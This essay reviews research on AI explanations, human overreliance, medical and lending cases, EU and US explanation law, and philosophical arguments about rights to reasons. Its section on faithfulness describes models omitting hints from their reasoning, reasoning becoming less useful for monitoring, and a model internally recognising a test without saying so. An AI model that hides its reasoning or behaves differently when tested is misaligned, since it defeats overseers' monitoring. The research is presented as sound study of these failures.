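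Accepting an AI output that is wrong is called overreliance. When researchers study it, it helps to know what each person would have decided without the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for leaving out this comparison. It lets researchers distinguish people the AI misled from people who would have made the mistake anyway. They can then count how often people gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and how often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

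Suppose a bank tests a loan officer on three equally hard sets of 100 old applications. It knows which borrowers repaid. In each set, the AI predicts 80 outcomes correctly and 20 wrongly. With made-up numbers, her results might look like this:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the AI, out of 7 | – | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Correct on the 80 the AI gets right | 56 | 64 | 72 |
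| Correct on the 20 the AI gets wrong | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct overall | 68 | 74 | 78 |

With the explanation, she catches only 30% of the AI's errors, down from 50%. Her trust, her agreement with the AI (from 74 applications to 86) and her overall score all rise, so a bank that looked only at those measures might well conclude that explanations work. If the bank employs her to catch the AI's errors, the explanation has made her worse at her job. The bank could get 80 applications right by following the AI without her.

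The AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so agreeing with it more often raises her overall score. The more accurate the AI is, the better an explanation will look on this measure, even if it only makes people agree.

### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who got AI advice with an explanation did about half a standard deviation better than people working alone. Most of that gain came from the advice. The explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations in the comparisons that isolated its effect (7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would beat about 54% of the people who got only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

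Even that may be too generous. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious flaws in their methods and 0.05 in the soundest ones, where it could have been due to chance. Haag also found no clear difference between types of explanation. Lists of the factors behind an output added 0.11, similar past cases added 0.07, and counterfactual explanations made no measurable difference. (These experiments tested people making decisions, not people affected by them.)

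Explanations seem to affect trust more than performance. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. But if the correlation came from comparing equal-sized groups with and without explanations, it would mean a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the effect on performance. The comparison is rough. When a questionnaire asks people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, both answers may just reflect how much they like it.

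People can also trust a tool because of who made it. In a project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of a Vienna district tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. They appreciated the detailed account of its calculations, but trusted it largely because researchers had made it rather than a company. Colleagues' involvement may similarly have increased trust in the opaque model at Tapestry.

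A person who checks an AI doesn't always improve the result, with or without explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed over 100 experiments and found that people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. It hurts in the loan officer's case, where the AI scores 80 alone and she scores 78 with its help. She may still be worth employing if the few errors she catches are the most harmful ones, but you can't tell that from average scores.

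Individual experiments openly disagree. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) states its result in its title. It cites a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions, and a study in which they did not improve biochemistry staff's trust in an AI. According to Haag, however, only five unusual results account for most of the disagreement about what explanations add. Without them, the average gain is still about 0.10.

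In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported that people who could see how a simple model priced apartments were better at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Explanations written by language models

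Earlier experiments mostly used charts and lists of factors as explanations, whereas language models write explanations in fluent prose, often without being asked. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional system whose answers and explanations came from ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do).

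| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Rating of the justification when right, out of 7 | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with right answers and, to a lesser extent, with wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 22% to 17%. That fall alone could be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people spot mistakes. People were as satisfied with the justification for a wrong answer as with that for a right one. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when it came without an explanation, but only 28% did when it came with one.

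Overall accuracy still rose a little, from about 45% to 48%, because the gain on right answers outweighed the loss on wrong ones. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from 63% to 72%. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have seen a large improvement and, like the bank with its loan officer, missed that its users were catching fewer errors.

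Links to sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and cutting agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the links eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, perhaps because people felt they already had reasons to agree.

However, people didn't open any links in three-quarters of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. This may be because careful people are more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly. Links also made people more confident in their answers, even though most of them hadn't read the sources.

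Some explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong. In the Brazil question, Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, and simple arithmetic with those figures would have refuted the answer. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

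The answers date from mid-2024. Newer models are more accurate and probably contradict themselves less, which would leave readers with fewer clues when an answer is wrong.

Letting people ask follow-up questions doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with examples of useful follow-up prompts and as many attempts as they liked. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, all for the better. Their confidence went up more than twice as often as it went down.

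### How an explanation can reassure without informing

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues used a prototype food recommendation app to test explanations that sound like reasons but contain no information, such as "You are seeing this recommendation because our algorithm found it suitable for you." People who got these reported about as much trust as people who got real explanations. With only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, but the result fits how people responded to links they never opened.

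Real explanations can have a similar effect alongside a useful one. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind the AI's advice. The AI was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its data to make it produce errors people could notice.

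The charts made the AI seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who thought so were more likely to give up right answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people let the AI correct their mistakes.

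This could explain why the average benefit is so small. The same chart can help a loan officer see that the AI has ignored something and convince her that it has already done the thinking. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the charts. They measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so people who had deferred to the AI may have called it competent to justify their decision.

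People can also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Chromik and colleagues studied this illusion of understanding in 2021 by showing SHAP explanations to people without technical training. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after they had to test what they knew. Researchers who only survey people about whether they understood an explanation will therefore record the higher rating.

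Still, satisfaction with an explanation can go along with better understanding. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people, mostly students, imaginary weather and sleep-tracking apps. Some saw a two-sentence explanation of how the app worked, and others saw the same information as a graph. People found the text more satisfying and felt that they understood it better. They also did better with the text when asked how the app worked, but they answered only one multiple-choice question for each app. Knowing that a forecast can be a few degrees out is also easier than noticing when a particular forecast is wrong.

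People may also prefer one explanation to another when neither helps them much. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied software that chooses its actions based on explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation of why it did so has six parts, including that a colleague was out of the office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough.

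Some evidence suggested that people preferred the shorter kind of answer and trusted the software more when they got it. But Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving any explanation, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Asking people to choose between two explanations, as many preference studies do, would not have revealed this.

### Two experiments with skin specialists

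Most of these experiments tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks. Two studies by overlapping teams tested doctors on a task they do at work, telling melanomas from harmless moles. In both, an AI named visible warning signs, such as black dots near the edge, and outlined them on the picture. In interviews, many clinicians ask for similar explanations.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Each clinician's accuracy was the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly.

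| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. They caught 32% of the AI's errors with explanations and 37% without. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the results with Theta.

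The clinicians could also see how certain the AI was, which doctors often ask for, but this did not make them much more cautious about uncertain advice. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, and they were only slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was confident.

Explanations did help in the later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with an AI, then diagnosed the same images with an AI that also gave explanations. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

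Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped more this time. The AI was more accurate. It showed only the warning sign it was most confident about, whereas the earlier version listed every sign it detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while the clinicians in the earlier study had to rate their trust and confidence as well.

These reasons are plausible, but given the sizes of the two studies, the difference between a gain of 0.9 points and one of 2.8 points could easily be chance. A true benefit of one or two points would fit both results. Also, the explanations came last in both studies, so practice may account for some of the gain.

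In the later study, which used eye tracking, the dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, they paused on about 23 points of the screen when they disagreed and about 17 when they agreed. Without explanations, the figures were about 20 and 14. But overreliance happens when a doctor agrees with an AI that is wrong, and a doctor who agrees has less reason to look again.

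More accurate diagnoses don't prove that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors, since they also agreed with it slightly more often when it gave explanations. All the images showed lesions that doctors had already found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the dermatologists had no information about the patients. A dermatologist in a clinic sees many more harmless moles and can ask the patient how long a mole has been there.

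### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation can mislead even a careful reader if it isn't faithful to what drove the output. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites the applicant's debts. The loan officer checks the debts, finds that they are correct, and approves the refusal without learning that the postcode was the main reason.

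To test for this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Models often don't acknowledge in their working a hint they were given. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests of two reasoning models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. How often they acknowledged a hint depended on the model's design, its training and the kind of hint, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

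Users may see even less than these tests suggest, because many systems write out their reasoning separately and then give a polished answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines whether the answer mentions the same influences as the reasoning, after an earlier comparison found a gap between them. It also cites research on models that reach an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

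These tests use artificial hints, which may be unusually easy to leave out. An explanation that omits a hint may still describe the rest of the model's reasoning accurately. A model's written steps are also more informative when it could not solve the problem without them, because they then have to contain much of the reasoning.

That safeguard seems to be weakening. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, their written explanations may cover less of what they do.

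One alternative is to look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn the numbers inside another into a written description, and a second to recover the numbers from that description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

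However, the training rewards recovering the numbers accurately and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. A description could therefore help the second model while misleading a human reader, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey argues that because written reasoning is becoming less valuable, it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

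An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. Theta's population figures showed that its claim about Brazil was wrong, whether or not the model had used them to reach that claim. Faithfulness matters far more when people want to know what the system itself is doing, for example whether it uses postcodes or behaves differently during tests.

The two skin cancer systems illustrate the difference. The 2024 version looked for warning signs and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two, so the signs it listed determined its diagnosis. To improve accuracy, the 2025 team trained a separate part of the system to make the diagnosis, so the signs determine it less directly. Yet it was the 2025 version whose explanations clearly improved the accuracy of the dermatologists, who could look at the mole and see whether a listed sign was there.

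### When explanations help

Explanations seem most useful when checking them takes less work than solving the problem. Finding a way through a maze is hard, but it is easy to see whether a suggested route hits a wall. The population figures in the Brazil example are almost as easy to check, as is a warning sign outlined on a photograph.

Loan decisions are harder to check. If a SHAP chart shows that an applicant's debts added 8 percentage points to the predicted chance of default, the loan officer can confirm that the debts belong to the applicant, but not that 8 points is the right amount. The officer could catch a wrong income or somebody else's file, but probably not a model that gives debts too much weight. The bank could find that error by comparing predictions with repayments.

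The reader also has to know enough about the subject to judge the explanation. In the 2024 skin cancer study, the clinicians who most often examined skin under magnification gained the most from explanations. Those who rarely did so had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The overall link between experience and benefit was weak, and the 2025 study found none, though it measured years in the profession instead of how often people used the technique. The clinician who recognised that a model's reliance on a hormone level made no sense had knowledge that the data scientist lacked.

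Expertise can also make people too ready to overrule an AI, as it seems to have done at Tapestry. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the deciding factor is whether the person is better than the AI at the task, which experience alone doesn't guarantee. An expert is more likely to find out whether she is better if she regularly learns which of her corrections were right.

Checking also takes time. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source spent about two minutes on a question, while people who ignored the links they were given spent about one. A doctor with a full waiting room may not have an extra minute for every patient, and an explanation she only glances at is more likely to reassure her than to help her find a mistake.

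Designers can make people stop and think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more than simply adding explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

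## What preferences can and cannot settle about oversight rules

A regulator who went by people's ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment would have rejected the designs that worked best. But some questions about oversight depend partly on what people value, not only on what works, such as whether a refused applicant deserves reasons and how many extra mistakes would be acceptable in order to provide them.

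### What the law requires now

The main legal rules on explaining AI decisions serve different people, and some don't apply yet.

| Rule | Whom it mainly serves | What it gives them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Affected person | An account of how the decision came about; a chance to contest it | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Organisation using the system | Outputs it can interpret; instructions | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
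| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | People overseeing the system | The means to understand, overrule and stop it | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Started August 2026 on paper |
| Regulation B (US) | Refused borrower | The principal reasons | In force |
| *Explaining decisions made with AI* (UK) | Organisations, for the sake of affected people | Advice on what to explain and how | Not binding |

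Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, except in certain cases, such as when they explicitly consent. Article 15 entitles people affected by such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed for years about whether that meant an explanation of their own case.

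In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The credit firm told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. It also gave her a score, but one that showed her credit was very good.

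An expert for the Austrian court thought she should get the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. But the EU court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

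Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that says so must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that an Austrian law generally denying people access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling covers only automated decisions, but a company can't always avoid it by having an employee sign the decision letter. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

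Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only to listed uses, including credit, hiring, public benefits and policing. It does not cover a diagnosis from an AI system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The British jurors made roughly the same distinction.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the quality management standard for high-risk systems had just come out and the rest were still in development.

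Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. However, it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

The high-risk rules also have a large exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that kept its old scoring system unchanged could stay outside these rules indefinitely, although the GDPR would still apply.

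In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, so a lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. But under the official commentary on the rule, lenders needn't describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a letter could say only "length of residence". A letter like that wouldn't have helped the woman in the earlier example, who found the bank's mistake because her letter listed the wrong income.

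The British guidance came out in 2020, a year after the juries. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute had already concluded in their interim report that no single approach would suit every decision. They listed seven things that could change what an explanation should contain, including how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the factors behind it, how much room there is for bias and how much the recipient knows about the subject. They also suggested that a juror who gave up an explanation of a diagnosis might still want to know how the hospital had checked the system.

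The final guidance accordingly describes six types of explanation, only one of which is about the reasons for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, safety and the system's wider impact. So the juries' votes seem to have influenced which kinds of explanation the regulator recommends more than whether organisations have to explain anything.

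### Whether proven accuracy should be enough

Some philosophers and doctors think lawmakers should worry less about explanation, at least in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for this in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They relied on evidence that patients got better. London argued that a diagnostic system should have to meet only that standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is simpler, some patients will go undiagnosed. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain enough in some other way to make up for the missed diagnoses.

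Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it is reliable. By their standard, a reliable system must do well in tests, and experts must also agree that its outputs are a sensible guide to the decision. A system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail even if it tested well, because nothing experts know suggests that faces reveal criminality. This condition is reasonable, but it requires somebody to know what the system bases its output on, which is already a basic explanation of how it works.

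Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 for a different reason. They argued that current methods can't give a doctor a trustworthy explanation of a decision about one patient, so hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead. They still thought these methods could help developers find faults.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) accepts part of London's argument. It argues that the comparison with aspirin shows that doctors shouldn't refuse all opaque systems, but not that there is nothing to gain from a system they can understand.

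Accuracy isn't always what doctors most want from an AI system. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists only wanted an AI to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves. One said that "it doesn't have to be very accurate". An accurate system also helps nobody if doctors won't use it because they can't understand it. Hatherley and colleagues think this gives developers a reason to build understandable systems, even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice.

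They also argue that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because the result depends on how doctors respond to it. Finally, they rely on Rudin to argue that the supposed loss of accuracy may be small or absent.

The point about patients' health is the strongest, and it makes the comparison with drugs count against London's argument. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, but most tests of medical AI measure only whether the output is correct, which is more like showing that a drug has the intended effect in a test tube. If AI had to meet the standard London describes, hospitals would need trials of how patients fare when doctors use the system, and developers have run few of those.

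But Hatherley and colleagues don't show that understandable systems do better in such trials. They argue that people reject algorithms they can't understand, and rely partly on the study by Yeomans and colleagues about predicting which jokes people find funny. The employees at Tapestry did the opposite, overruling the simple model more often. A hospital would have to test both systems to find out which leads to better care.

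Hatherley and colleagues mention that the British jury votes appear to support London's view that patients care more about whether something works than how it works. The votes do show that, but they can't help decide whether a more accurate system leads to better care. The jurors chose among systems whose accuracy they took as given, and nobody told them how often doctors would ignore a system's right answers or accept its wrong ones.

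### Whether better outcomes require explanations

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people who put accuracy first do so because they care about outcomes. He adds that good outcomes usually depend on explanations, because human oversight works badly without them.

Much of his evidence is about people who fail to use accurate advice well. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right with its help, compared with 55.5% for people without it. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. (These figures are hard to reconcile. If people took the AI's side in the other 28% of disagreements, they should have gained about eight percentage points, so the group with the AI may simply have started out worse.)

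In a study of 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job applicants with an AI's help, people trusted the AI too much. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Something similar happened in a study of 758 consultants. On a business problem that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, handled poorly, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. A short training session made the drop larger, at 29% compared with 16% without the training.

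These studies support Buijsman's claim that you can't predict how good the final decisions will be from a system's accuracy, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. He acknowledges that the usual kinds, such as counterfactuals and lists of factors, have done little to improve people's performance. He thinks this is because they don't produce real understanding, since people who see them are no better at predicting what the system will do next. He expects better explanations to work, and cites a few experiments in which explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance.

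Buijsman may turn out to be right, but the theory is hard to test because whenever an explanation fails to help, Buijsman can say it wasn't good enough. A regulator who has to write a rule now needs to know whether the explanations companies can provide today improve decisions, and on average they barely do.

Buijsman is more convincing about what happens after a decision. Suppose our refused applicant agrees that she has been in her job for only six months, but thinks this shouldn't count against her because she did the same work for another employer for ten years. She isn't disputing any fact, so seeing her data or knowing that the system is right 80% of the time won't help her. To make her case, she has to know that the system treated a short time in the job as a warning sign. The bank could also use her complaint to improve the system.

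He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in spite of all these problems, there is no argument from outcomes against using it. He would rather avoid the problem by keeping AI away from the final decision, and he gives three examples:

- In sepsis care, a system suggests which conditions a doctor should consider and which tests would settle the question. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
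- In a Swedish breast screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan separately, instead of the usual two radiologists. A woman had further tests if either of them saw something suspicious.
- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically. Employees decide all the others without any help from the AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

Our bank could copy the insurer by lending automatically to people with good scores and sending everyone else to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. Anyone refused a loan would then get reasons from a human.

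But those reasons might come with more mistakes. In the last section's made-up example, the loan officer judged 68 of every 100 applications correctly on her own, and the AI judged 80 correctly. If those rates held for 300 applicants with poor scores, the officer would get about 36 more of them wrong than the AI would. The employee may also guess that a file is on her desk because the system didn't like it, which would make her judgement less independent than it looks. Buijsman's designs make a decision explainable, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for that.

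### Rights that a majority can't give away

Other philosophers think people are owed explanations whether or not these improve the results. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that everyone has a right to "informed self-advocacy". As Buijsman summarises her argument, people need to understand the rules that govern them so they can plan ahead, and to know what went wrong so they can hold somebody to account. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to make decisions about others have power over them, and must answer for that power even when they use it well.

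If Vredenburgh is right, a vote can't settle whether an AI system must explain its decisions. Of the 36 British jurors, 31 chose the unexplained system for strokes. On her view, they could give up an explanation for themselves, but not for the other five or for a patient who wasn't a juror. Similarly, a town can't abolish the right to a lawyer just because most residents never expect to need one.

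The GDPR limits even what people can give up for themselves. Someone can explicitly consent to an automated decision, but the company must still let them ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

The jurors' reasons fit Vredenburgh's theory better than their votes do. When jurors wanted an explanation, it was mainly so that people could improve or challenge a decision, the two purposes Vredenburgh describes. Explaining a diagnosis might not help patients plan ahead, but a patient whose stroke the system missed could still want to know what went wrong.

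The most serious objection is that giving one person an explanation can harm someone else. Suppose the only way to explain kidney allocations is to use a less accurate system, and five more transplants fail each year as a result. Those five patients also have rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in its ruling that the right to data protection is not absolute and must be balanced against other rights, though it added that the result shouldn't be a refusal to provide any information.

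It is also unclear how much explanation these rights call for. Some philosophers, including Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that organisations publish what a system is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and what biases it has. This would let people object to the whole system without anyone understanding how it works. But a system that works well overall can still get one woman's application wrong, and she couldn't use the published figures to show that it had.

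A right to explanation is therefore easiest to defend when a decision has gone against someone who could act on the reasons, and hardest to defend when giving an explanation would make other people's decisions worse. Between those two cases, someone has to weigh the benefit to the person against the harm to others, and what people want becomes relevant again.

### Where stated preferences mislead

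A government could find a survey to justify almost any rule on explanation. It could cite the British polls to support a rule that puts explanation first, or the jury votes on strokes and kidneys to support the opposite. A choice experiment could favour either rule, depending on the range of accuracy it offered. Some of these shifts reflect real differences between cases, and people are entitled to say that their answer depends on the case. But a regulator can't tell from a single survey how much of the variation reflects such differences. One precaution would be to ask about a specific system, giving the measured error rates of the actual alternatives, in at least two wordings, and to rely only on conclusions that both wordings support.

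Better questions won't help with matters that respondents have no way to judge. The Austrian phone customer received an explanation that would have seemed fine on its own, because "equal weighting" sounds simple and fair. She could tell something was wrong only because her good score didn't fit the refusal. If the credit firm had sent an equally false explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it and might have given it the top rating in a satisfaction survey.

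Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires access to the system. An auditor could change the facts that the explanation cites, or facts that it leaves out, such as the postcode, then run the application again and see whether the score changes. An applicant can't do this, and people's preference for one explanation over another is weak evidence of which would pass this test.

Bias is just as hard to see from a single case. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications from each of two equally creditworthy groups and refuses 30% of one and 36% of the other. Every refusal letter accurately cites debts or late payments, so an applicant who reads only her own letter can't discover the difference. An auditor who compares the refusal rates can, and chance would rarely produce a six-point gap in groups of that size. With only 50 applicants in each group, the margin of error would be about 18 points,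 and the auditor couldn't be sure that the gap wasn't due to chance.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that overseers can find discrimination by looking at outcomes, without understanding the model. They need to know which group each person belongs to, but companies often aren't supposed to use that information. The European Union has therefore extended an exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

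Explanations are still useful because a gap in outcomes doesn't reveal its cause. The bank might need to look inside the model to learn that postcodes were responsible, but it would first have to notice the gap. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues valued an explanation about twice as much as an independent audit for bias, understandably, since each of them would get the explanation but might never hear about the audit. A regulator who followed their priorities would spend money on the measure less likely to uncover discrimination.

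A deeper problem with the questions about accuracy is that they treat a system's accuracy as known. Researchers tell people that one system is right 95% of the time and ask whether they would give that up for an explanation. In practice, a hospital can't be sure of such a figure, and oversight exists in large part to find out how accurate a system is and for whom.

Sometimes the figure can't be measured directly. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could be turning away thousands of good borrowers while its records show very few mistakes. An employer has the same problem with applicants it didn't hire. Even a well-measured figure may not reveal strange failures. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, which nobody would have predicted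 from an overall percentage.

Suppose an opaque system scored 95% in tests at other hospitals, but there is a one in five chance that it relies on something peculiar to those hospitals and will be right only 70% of the time at a new one. Its expected accuracy at the new hospital is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A readable system that scored 92%, and that the new hospital's doctors have checked for such problems, would be the better choice even for someone who cared only about accuracy. A survey respondent who saw only the figures 95% and 92% would probably pick the opaque system.

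The hospital could also address the doubt by testing the opaque system on its own patients. If it still scored 95%, accuracy would no longer be a reason to choose the readable system, so the doubt doesn't always justify choosing one. But people who chose accuracy in a survey haven't told a regulator to stop asking for explanations, because explanations are one way to check whether the accuracy is real.

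### Where preferences should count

Experts can measure how many mistakes a system makes, but they have no special authority on which mistakes are worse. Our bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is 15% or more. That makes sense if a default costs the bank about 5.7 times as much as it earns from a repaid loan, because the expected gain and loss are then about equal at 15% (0.85 × 1 ≈ 0.15 × 5.7). The calculation leaves out the loss to an applicant who would have repaid and now can't buy a car to get to work. How much her loss should matter is a question of values, and it seems reasonable to ask people like her.

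Preferences are a good guide to oversight rules if the question gives people something definite to weigh. Wang and colleagues did this for hiring by stating how often each system wrongly rejected people. Their estimate of what an explanation is worth to job seekers is too rough to write into a law, but a regulator could use it as evidence about hiring. It can't be applied to stroke care, where the same loss of accuracy could kill someone.

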